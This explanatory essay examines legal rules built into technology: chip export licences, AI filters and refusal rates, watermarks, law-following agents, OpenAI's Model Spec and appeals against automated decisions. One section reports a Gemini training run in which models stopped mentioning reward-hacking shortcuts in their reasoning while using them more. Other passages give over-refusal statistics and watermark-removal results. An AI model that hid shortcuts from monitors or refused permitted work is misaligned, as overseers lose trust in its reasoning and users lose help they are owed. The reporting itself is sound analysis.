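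### When a mistake turns into an outage

If a report wrongly suggests that a Malaysian university has lost its chips, an official can call the university. The university may have to spend a week checking serial numbers, but the chips keep working in the meantime, so it can still run its experiments.

If a licence server makes the same mistake, the chips stop working. A data centre that rents out 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $960,000 a day. Its customers might include a hospital or a bank that had nothing to do with the dispute. An attacker could cause the same damage by blocking licence renewals, without breaking into the chips.

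An expiring licence also ends if nobody acts, much as many families lost Medicaid coverage over a missed form when American states carried out renewals. The owner has to notice any problem and persuade the issuer to fix it before the licence expires.

A long enough licence would prevent much of this harm. Suppose each licence lasts 90 days and owners normally renew every 30. An owner who is wrongly refused renewal still has 60 days to get the decision reversed. A smuggler who moves a chip to China just after a renewal can use it for 90 days, but that is only about 5% of a five-year working life, so giving honest owners two months to correct a mistake weakens the policy very little. A command that disables a chip immediately would give them no time to do so.

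Long licences don't help if the law changes but the chips can't be updated. The US government has allowed some Nvidia H200 chips into China case by case, while one of the measures now attached to the defence bill would ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months. A chip permanently blocked from running in China would stay blocked even after Congress let the ban lapse.

### How an owner could cheat

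A smuggler who has the chip can study it for months to find its secret key, just as a film buyer can search her player for the key. If he extracted it, he could copy it to a cheap computer near the server in Singapore, which would answer every message on time while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. An inspector who opened the rack in Singapore would find the chip missing. Moved labels can fool an inspector but don't affect a chip's key, so there is good reason to combine inspections with timed messages.

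Cheating is harder to spread with chips than with films because, if each chip has its own key, extracting one key unlocks only that chip. If the extraction costs $50,000 in a specialist laboratory and the chip is worth $30,000, a smuggler has no reason to do it.

A flaw in the firmware would change this calculation. If a team spent $1 million finding a way to switch off the check on every chip of the same model, the cost for 10,000 chips would be $100 each. The manufacturer could release a fix, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. If licences expire, the issuer can refuse to renew them until the owner updates the firmware, but this wouldn't help if the flaw let the chip run without a licence.

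The opponent may also be much more capable than the people who broke DVD copy protection. A government that wants advanced chips can pay for laboratories, recruit insiders and keep its methods secret. CSET's more modest aim for location checks seems realistic. The checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading them, though Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

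### Who could change the rules?

Any system that enforces export rules needs updates, because the rules change and engineers make mistakes. Those updates could also add rules that nobody mentioned when the chips were sold. The United States might begin by disabling smuggled chips and later threaten to disable an ally's data centres during a trade dispute. A manufacturer might use licences to stop owners from reselling their chips, much as printer makers have tried to block other companies' toner.

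Even location reports can be put to new uses. The Huizenga amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. Verifying a treaty might be an excellent use, but countries that accepted the tracking to catch smugglers might not have agreed to it.

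The amendment's limits on kill switches are weaker than they first appear. Although it doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, it doesn't forbid them, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. It also calls for yearly reviews of ways to prevent "unauthorized use". If Congress means to rule out disabling chips, it should forbid it explicitly.

A flexHEG system could require several parties to approve each change, such as three of five governments, so that no single country could shut down everyone else's chips. But urgent repairs take longer when more parties must agree, as Compound's users discovered. One solution is to let any one party restore the previous rules while requiring broad agreement to add a restriction. That would make mistakes quick to reverse, but it would also let one dishonest party undo a legitimate limit.

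Foreign customers have to trust these safeguards as well. If they think the U.S. government can turn off their computers, some will buy from other suppliers, and American rules will not control those chips. Huizenga's amendment partly addresses this problem. It would require the Commerce Department to assess foreign competitors every year, and would let it waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and other conditions were met.

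### Why the record of other systems may be too gloomy

Unlike most things that governments and companies have tried to control with software, the most advanced AI chips are designed by only a few companies, so a regulator can check a handful of designs instead of millions of products. By contrast, New York's rule on 3D printers has to work even when someone draws a new gun part.

The chips also sit in large groups. If a million exported chips were spread evenly over 200 data centres, each would have 5,000. A network fault that cut off two centres would produce 10,000 alerts, but an official could resolve them with two telephone calls. YouTube can't resolve its flags this way because the videos come from millions of unrelated people.

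Most data centre owners have lawyers and a direct relationship with the manufacturer, unlike a pensioner whose fingerprint a scanner rejects. These owners are likely to notice a mistake at once and complain loudly. Small cloud companies and universities may find it harder to get an answer, and so may customers who rent chips and don't know why their work has stopped.

An AI chip can be worth tens of thousands of dollars, so companies can afford to spend more on checking each one than a state can spend on checking a bag of rice. A secure key or an occasional inspection costs little compared with the chip.

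None of this will do much about the chips already in China. Their users have no reason to install tracking software, and a new export rule gives the Commerce Department no practical way to make them do so. Those chips will matter less as they wear out and newer models overtake them, much as thieves ran out of cars without immobilisers. But a buyer who can't get a new chip may keep an old one running for years.

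## What would follow from building legal rules into AI models?

An AI model works from the request itself, so it could apply rules about purpose, such as a ban on helping someone commit fraud. AI chips can't apply such rules because they have no information about what their calculations are for. Developers already build limits into models. Some lawyers want to go further and make AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money or signing contracts, obey the law much as human employees must.

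### Filters, training and marks

Developers can limit a model with filters, which are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes filters ranging from simple keyword checks to a second language model prompted to classify the material as harmful or not.

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse certain requests by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding it for similar ones. A third design leaves the content alone but marks it as AI-made.

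| Design | Legal duty it can serve | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Bans on supplying particular material, such as images of child abuse | Mostly as a rule, blocking whatever scores above a threshold |
| Trained refusals and values | General duties not to help with crimes or cause foreseeable harm | Mostly by judgment, within some fixed limits |
| Mark on AI-made content | Laws that require disclosure | As a rule, marking everything the system produces |

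In Grimmelmann's broad sense, a trained model also applies a rule, because its program determines how likely each reply is. But in practice it works more like a standard, because nobody wrote that rule down and the model can respond to facts that nobody listed in advance.

Marking is the only one of the three designs that European and Californian law specifically requires developers to build. Most refusals come from company policy, which can be stricter than the law. For example, a model may refuse to tell a novelist how her villain would launder money, even though her question is legal.

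People can get round all three kinds of safeguard.

### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Developers have to measure two kinds of error, because a model that refused everything would never give an unsafe answer. For Google's Gemini models, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* uses the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a model refuses (the false positive rate) and the share of harmful requests that it answers unsafely (the false negative rate).

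In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters for dangerous weapons information on 10,000 prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, but the filters made the model about 24% more expensive to run. An earlier version of the filters had refused far too many harmless questions.

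A newer version refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000, according to a January 2026 paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic. That rate is very good, but a service that handled a billion requests a day would still refuse 500,000 of them. The rate alone also doesn't show how many of the refused requests were harmless.

These filters look for a narrow set of dangerous subjects, which is easier than filtering a broader range. In a test that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, filters blocked 97–99% of harmful requests and 2–5% of helpful ones. The test included only 200 requests, and the exact rates are out of date because it used models from 2023. But if harmful requests are rare, most of the blocked requests could be harmless, as with upload filters.

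Trained refusals involve a similar trade-off. In 2025, Justin Cui and colleagues presented OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that refused harmful requests more often generally refused these harmless ones more often too.

A model can sometimes give a partial answer instead of answering fully or refusing. In August 2025 OpenAI described training GPT-5 to judge whether its answer would be safe, instead of only whether the request looked suspicious. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together can learn what to keep apart without getting instructions for making a poisonous gas. A binary filter would have to allow or block the whole answer.

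### The duty to mark AI-made content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them as artificial. The marks must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Article 50 exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

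The same article gives other duties to the people and organisations that use these systems. They must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic AI imitations of real people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This division of labour is sensible because the machine can mark nearly everything with little judgment, while people decide what counts as a matter of public interest.

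California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed hidden information about which system made the content and when, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that detects the provider's own content. From January 2027, large online platforms must let users see this kind of information and may not knowingly remove it.

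The rule for platforms matters because one common mark is a signed record attached to the file, and that record can disappear when a website converts the file. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video carrying such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about where the video came from.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a method for watermarking text. A secret rule divides the possible next words into two groups, and the model slightly favours one group without readers noticing. Software that has the rule counts the words from the favoured group and calculates how likely that count would be in unmarked text.

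Suppose favoured words make up half of ordinary writing but 70% of the model's output. If somebody rewrites half of a 200-word passage from the model, only the untouched half keeps the pattern.

| Text | Favoured words expected | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 200 words, half rewritten | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
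| 20 words, unedited | 14 | About 1 in 17 |

The watermark survives in the half-rewritten passage, but the evidence is much weaker. A teacher who treated 120 favoured words as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse about one in 350 honest students. The test is nearly worthless for a short message.

Image watermarks can survive ordinary changes such as cropping and compression, but they are less resistant to deliberate removal. Fahad Shamshad and colleagues, who won a watermark-removal contest at a major AI conference in 2024, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with little damage to the images.

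Marking is therefore most useful for content from people who aren't trying to hide where it came from. A missing mark is poor evidence that a person made the content, since it may have lost its mark or come from a system that never added one.

### AI agents that follow the law

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed "law-following AI", arguing that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the limits of the law, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the proposal to the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An accountant who falsifies records on her employer's orders is still responsible, because agency law assumes that she has her own duty to obey the law. An AI agent would likewise refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would serve its user's interests.

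The argument applies most strongly to governments. An official who wants to spy on political opponents normally needs help from other people, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist. With enough obedient AI agents, the official wouldn't need human help.

This design also addresses the rigidity of earlier systems. An AI agent driving a car with a bleeding passenger could consider how bad the injury was, how far away the hospital was and whether the road was empty. It might conclude that the law would excuse speeding, without anyone having to write that exception in advance.

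But flexibility makes compliance less certain. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that properly working machines are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". That describes a speed limiter, but training a model to follow the law only makes compliance more likely. The model might misread the statute, miss an important fact or wrongly decide that an exception applies.

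### Whose law, and whose interpretation?

An AI agent may work for a company in Texas, run on a server in Ireland and deal with a customer in Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime. If it has to obey every law that might apply, it will refuse to help with much ordinary political speech. If it obeys only its user's law, it may break the law of the country where it acts. A dictator could also pass a law requiring every agent to report dissidents, and a law-following agent would report them.

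O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this problem by concentrating on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, such as the laws against murder and fraud. Most countries agree on much of this law. Somebody still has to choose which laws to include, and for now that would probably be the company that trains the model.

Agreeing on which laws to build into a model wouldn't settle what each law means. Legally trained coders disagreed about the same provisions of Australia's copyright statute, and an AI agent would constantly face similar questions of interpretation. Human lawyers give different advice, and courts eventually choose between the competing readings. If a hundred million people used agents based on the same model, one reading could become the practical rule for all of them before any court had considered it.

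Reviewing an agent's decisions is the hardest part. When an agent wrongly refuses to send a lawful payment, there may be no official decision to appeal, and the user may simply give up. If it wrongly decides that an illegal act is lawful, nobody may notice until someone is harmed. The agent could refuse only clear violations and send doubtful cases to a lawyer, but it would then lose much of the speed that makes it worth using.

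Some laws also fit AI badly because legislators wrote them for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI systems do it much faster or on a huge scale. Its example is many sophisticated agents learning to defeat safeguards against market manipulation. AI systems that obeyed existing law perfectly could still cause harms that the law doesn't yet cover.

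The paper also notes that many legal rules depend on intent, which doesn't apply straightforwardly to AI. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem by looking at the programmer's state of mind. This approach is less helpful with a model that learned its behaviour from training, because no programmer chose the particular act.

### OpenAI moves toward judgment

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions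 don't address.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a section on using context to work out what people want. Under the new text, a model should not follow instructions only literally. It also should not privately decide what someone "really" wants, since that would replace the person's judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should leave the decision to her.

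This is evidence that a leading developer no longer thinks detailed instructions are enough, but the change is smaller than it first appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions and basically the same order of priority among instructions. Mowshowitz still considers the Spec a set of "rules of action", whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character. The guidance OpenAI retired was mainly about style, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, so its removal doesn't show that the company has loosened any legal limit.

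The revision may even give the law a bigger role. According to Mowshowitz, the description of the highest-level instructions, which developers and users can't override, now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". That phrase works as a standard because it covers millions of pages of law without listing any, and leaves the model to work out which laws apply.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when values conflict. This seems an important weakness in a document that relies on judgment. Human trainees learn what "reasonable" means largely from borderline cases, many of which courts publish. OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), so it's too early to measure whether the Spec has improved their decisions.

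### When a penalty hides the problem

Training a model to obey a rule can teach it to satisfy whatever the trainer is measuring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) contains a clear example.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, they sometimes find ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Google penalised these shortcuts, but in one training run it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too, so a model could lose points for mentioning a shortcut there.

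Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking quickly, when it was probably getting worse. In a comparable run after Google fixed the mistake, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

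*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for the written reasoning). It argues that such accidents can lead models to disguise deliberate misbehaviour as an honest mistake, and that later models may inherit the habit if they learn from the affected ones. It adds that Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on monitoring the reasoning.

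MiDAS also relied on a poor substitute for what it was meant to detect, but its forms didn't make unemployed people in Michigan better at fraud. Training, by contrast, changes a model in whatever way raises its score. A regulator could repeat Google's accident by fining companies whenever a model's reasoning mentions breaking the law. Companies would then have a reason to train their models to stop mentioning it, and inspectors would lose one of their best ways of finding violations.

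### Who is allowed to test the safeguards?

Outside researchers can find errors that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publish. Some of their tests involve trying to make a model break its rules, and in 2023 and 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201, the American ban on breaking digital locks. The original petition concerned bias in generative AI, but other researchers wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" more broadly, including harmful answers.

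In October 2024, Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights, called the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. But she recommended against an exemption because she thought section 1201 wasn't what was stopping the researchers.

Her first reason was that companies run these models on their own servers. A provider can close a researcher's account or limit requests even if copyright law allows the research, so an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't restore access.

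The second was that the tests probably didn't break a digital lock. A lock, in the legal sense, requires a user to supply something, such as a password, before she can get in. A model's safeguards don't work that way, because anyone with an account can use the system and an almost endless variety of requests will get through. Most courts that had considered the question had also held that using a valid password without the owner's permission isn't circumvention.

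The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on exemptions, agreed with most of this but still supported an exemption. It thought getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions could count as breaking a lock. It also believed the academics who said that section 1201 discouraged their work. Perlmutter wanted a specific example of a project abandoned because of the ban, and found none. Such examples are hard to collect, because a researcher who drops an idea early may leave no record of it.

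Perlmutter worried that granting an exemption would imply that anyone outside it was breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked the Office to clarify the law, welcomed her reasoning because researchers can cite it if a company threatens to sue them under section 1201. But her refusal to grant one doesn't guarantee them protection, and they may still face claims under other laws, including the main federal anti-hacking law.

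The evidence before the Office suggests that account closures were a more immediate obstacle than lawsuits. One team left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main study partly because repeated tests led to suspensions. Another researcher finished his study of whether Midjourney's image generator copied protected works, although the company repeatedly banned him and didn't refund his subscriptions.

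Providers have some good reasons to close accounts. A request for dangerous information looks much the same whether it comes from a professor or a criminal, and large numbers of test requests cost money to process. But the power to close accounts also lets a company shut out people who are looking for its mistakes. In a 2024 paper that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, Shayne Longpre and colleagues call on companies to commit to protecting good-faith research. They acknowledge that shielding researchers from lawsuits wouldn't by itself stop a provider from suspending their accounts.

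## How can an embedded rule be made correctable?

People can challenge a computer's result only if they can get evidence of how it was reached. For more than a decade, many people who ran Britain's post office branches could not get that evidence. Bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office blamed the branch operators. Diver (2022) explains in *Digisprudence* that when Horizon detected a shortfall, it cut off the operator's access to the relevant logs. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. They wrongly convicted over 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting, and did not directly consider the bugs until 2019.

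Diver argues that anyone who designs software to control people's behaviour should make sure those people can contest it in court. Diver adds four requirements to address features that make software hard to challenge.

| Feature of software | Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid rules | Choice | Offering users suitable options when they can still use them |
| Opacity | Transparency | Disclosing who made the system, what it is for and how it works |
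| Immediate effect | Delay | Leaving time to think or object before the next step |
| Resistance to change | Oversight | Letting the maker review and correct the system after release |

A system can partly make up for weakness on one requirement with strength on another. For example, governments wrote Covid-19 lockdown rules in a hurry but had to reassess them periodically. Diver accepts that the scheme depends on designers wanting to do the right thing. A company that profits from a lock or filter may not want to, so most remedies need some legal force.

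### Finding errors before launch

Citron proposed several remedies in 2008 after studying Colorado's benefits system. Agencies would publish their source code and let the public comment on a system's design through review boards. They would also leave discretionary decisions to people. Citron takes a law's statement that an official "may" do something as a sign that software shouldn't decide it.

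France published the source code of its income tax program in 2016, but held back part of it for security reasons. Researchers couldn't fully reproduce the tax calculation until the tax authority gave them the missing part. Even complete code helps only people who can read it, so a benefits adviser would probably find published test cases more useful.

A test case describes an imaginary applicant and gives the legally correct answer. Citron wants independent policy experts to write many unusual test cases, and agencies to run them before launch, during the rollout and whenever policy changes. A test case about a cancer patient with modest savings would have exposed one of Colorado's unlawful Medicaid rules. Contractors did not test the Colorado system adequately, and Citron doubts that companies competing on price will pay for testing unless the contract requires it.

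A supplier could write code that passes the known tests and fails on other cases, so Citron suggests changing the tests constantly and perhaps keeping some secret. Volkswagen went further by selling about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. Outside testers therefore need to check a system on real cases as well as the examples its owner expects. Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue in *The Scored Society* that regulators should have the power to test the systems companies use to score people.

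### Records and reasons

An audit trail records the facts and the rule behind each step of a decision, and who entered the facts. Colorado's system didn't keep one, so a family that lost Medicaid might have needed an expert to work out why.

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone partly by weighing its cost against its likely benefit. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to find a coding error that cost one child $2,000 in medical care. The fee is far more than that child lost, but if the same error affects 5,000 children, it comes to $10 per child. Citron wants courts to count the other children too. An audit trail would also make the expert's work much cheaper.

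An audit trail is little use if the system's owner can withhold it, as the people who ran Post Office branches discovered. After the Horizon ruling in 2019, some experts proposed that courts presume software is fallible, reversing the existing legal presumption. Even an accurate trail may show only that the computer correctly applied the wrong rule, so somebody still has to compare that rule with the law.

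The person affected also needs reasons she can understand. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must explain which personal data it used and how. Saying how different data would have changed the result may help, but handing over the algorithm alone isn't enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

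Under this standard, a Robodebt letter might have read: "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight. If you earned nothing while claiming, you owe nothing." Many people would have spotted the mistake at once. But this wording would not have helped people who never received the letter or no longer had their payslips.

### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Governments often promise that a person will check the computer's decisions. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) calls this the default safeguard in new American policy on government AI. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies call for. Reviewers tend to defer to the computer, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

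One of Green's examples comes from London, where police officers checked facial recognition matches before stopping anyone. Researchers who observed the trials reported that officers judged 26 of 42 matches credible, but only eight proved correct. The check had some effect, since officers rejected the other 16 matches, but most of the people they stopped had been misidentified.

Reviewers may be better at catching a system's errors when they have other information. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff could also consult the allegations and family records, and they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

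Citron recommends training reviewers to resist "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer too much, and making them explain in writing why they relied on the computer. Citron cites studies in which both helped, but Green, in a later survey, is more doubtful about training. Written reasons can also turn into stock phrases. A better check would be to slip known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they add fake weapons to luggage scans. Before an agency adopts a system, Green would make it produce evidence that human oversight works and then seek public approval.

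A reviewer also needs the power to reverse the result. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says that with some newer Australian systems, even a tribunal can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. If the fault is in the rule and nobody has changed it, the new decision will probably be just as wrong.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent. Green points out that an organisation can avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

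The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. Without this rule, the agency could say that the bank had made the decision, while the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score. There will still be arguments about how much reliance counts as "strongly". The rule surely covers a score if a lender rejects 99 of 100 low scorers, but it may not if the lender rejects 60.

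EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that a European Commission proposal to change Article 22 would stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states' governments appeared to have dropped the change from an early compromise text. The governments' negotiating position dates from 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article remains in force.

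The EU's AI Act will require that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to override them. Most of those duties won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028 because of a postponement described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

### Protecting people during an appeal

An appeal that takes three months does much less harm if the penalty is delayed until the appeal is decided. Americans who appeal against losing Medicaid can usually keep their coverage until the hearing if they ask in time. But a state may bill them for their care if they lose, which could deter people with good cases. New applicants get no such protection because they have no coverage to keep.

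People also need a manual fallback, like the one in Andhra Pradesh, when a scanner or network fails. Dishonest officials can exploit it, so an agency should watch how often each office uses it. If one agent records 40% of payments by hand and similar agents record 5%, an inspector should visit, but the workers should get paid in the meantime.

Penalties for wrongful blocking would give companies a reason to avoid it. American copyright law already makes people liable if they knowingly make a false claim that a video infringes. Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music under this provision in 2007, after it had YouTube remove her 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. The case lasted more than ten years. An appeals court held that rights holders must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief that the use was not fair, even if mistaken, protects them from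 liability.

Requiring proof of bad faith is too forgiving for notices sent by software, because perhaps nobody formed any belief about the video. A fixed payment for every wrongful block, without such proof, would be easier to enforce. But a company might respond by blocking almost nothing, so the law would also have to penalise serious failures to block.

### Expiry dates and limits on purpose

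An expiry date makes a legislature decide whether to keep a rule, and it should apply to the restriction rather than to exemptions from it. The American ban on breaking digital locks does the opposite, because the ban is permanent and the exemptions expire every three years. Legislatures can also renew a rule out of habit. The surveillance power that the National Security Agency had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk was first due to expire in 2005, but Congress repeatedly extended it, and it lapsed only in 2020. A requirement to publish error rates before each renewal vote would at least give legislators evidence to discuss.

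A statute can also limit what a system may be used for. Germany's motorway toll for lorries relies partly on cameras that read number plates, and the toll law forbids using the data for anything else, including criminal investigations. When police were hunting a man who had shot at other vehicles on the motorways, they had to install their own number plate readers, and they arrested him in 2013. The restriction made the investigation harder, and senior police officers called for access to the toll data. A future parliament could grant it by changing the law.

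The GDPR contains a more general limit on reusing personal data for new purposes. EDRi warns that the Commission's proposal would weaken this limit by treating all further use for research as compatible with the original purpose. According to EDRi, the proposal defines research broadly enough to cover commercial AI development.

### Australia after Robodebt

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions, more than three years after the Royal Commission reported. The commission recommended only that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the recommendation to consider a framework, which did not commit it to adopting one.

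*Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports the government's July 2026 announcement that the Attorney-General would lead work on the framework.

In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026). According to an article Chaney posted (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

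The government has proposed more automation in the national disability insurance scheme. Its bill, quoted in Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, allows automation even where a decision involves discretion, "an evaluative judgement" or forming "a state of mind". Citron would leave such decisions to people. Santow and Sacher (2026) called the plan "baffling" so soon after Robodebt, and said the bill should specify which decisions are safe to automate.

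Efforts to strengthen outside scrutiny have made more progress. The Royal Commission found that some officials had tried to mislead the Ombudsman about Robodebt. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes government legislation that would make it an offence to withhold reasonable help from the Ombudsman's investigators. The bill makes an exception when access would put records at unacceptable risk, and an uncooperative agency might try to interpret that exception too broadly.

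### When is blocking worth it?

Even with good appeals, blocking can do more harm than good. The alternatives are to hold suspicious acts until a person has reviewed them, or to let them go ahead and deal with violations afterward. Compared with acting afterward, automatic blocking pays only if:

harm prevented per correct block > cost of a wrongful block × (wrongful blocks ÷ correct blocks)

The upload filter in the earlier example blocked 9,999 lawful videos and 90 unlawful ones, or about 111 wrongful blocks for each correct one. If a wrongful block costs the uploader $100, a correct block must prevent more than $11,110 of harm for the filter to do more good than harm.

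Now suppose people review all 10,089 flagged videos before the filter blocks any, at $5 each. They release 95% of the lawful videos but let through 20% of the unlawful ones. Reviewing costs about $50,000, and the remaining 500 wrongful blocks cost another $50,000. Review stops 72 unlawful videos, so it is worthwhile if each would have done more than about $1,400 of harm. Automatic blocking stops 18 more but costs about $900,000 more, or $50,000 for each additional video stopped.

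| Harm prevented by stopping one unlawful video | Cheapest approach in this example |
|---|---|
| Less than $1,400 | Act afterward |
| $1,400 to $50,000 | Hold for review |
| More than $50,000 | Block automatically |

Only harm that can't be undone later counts in favor of acting beforehand. If an unlawful video would cost a musician $2,000, review is the best choice. But if she can easily recover $1,500 from the uploader, stopping the video prevents only $500 of lasting harm, and it's better to act afterward. If the uploader is anonymous or has no money, the full $2,000 counts.

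The risk of catastrophic harm can justify a filter that is usually wrong. Suppose answering a request for help with a biological weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The expected harm from answering is $1 million, so with the same error rates and costs, automatic blocking is clearly worthwhile.

A fast appeal might reduce the cost of a wrongful block from $100 to $5 if every lawful uploader can restore her video within minutes. Blocking would then be worthwhile if a correct block prevented more than about $560 of harm, and employees would not need to review every flag. But if half of the lawful uploaders never appeal and still lose $100 each, the average cost of a wrongful block is $52.50 and the threshold rises to about $5,800.

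The operator needs to know how many people with a good case don't appeal. It can estimate this by having reviewers carefully check a random sample of blocks, including those that nobody disputed.

The calculation also treats 100 people losing $1 each as equivalent to one person losing $100. That is reasonable when the loss is a delayed holiday video, but not when a ration scanner turns away the same widow every month. A legislature could reasonably forbid a scanner from withholding her food, even if the total savings exceeded the total losses.
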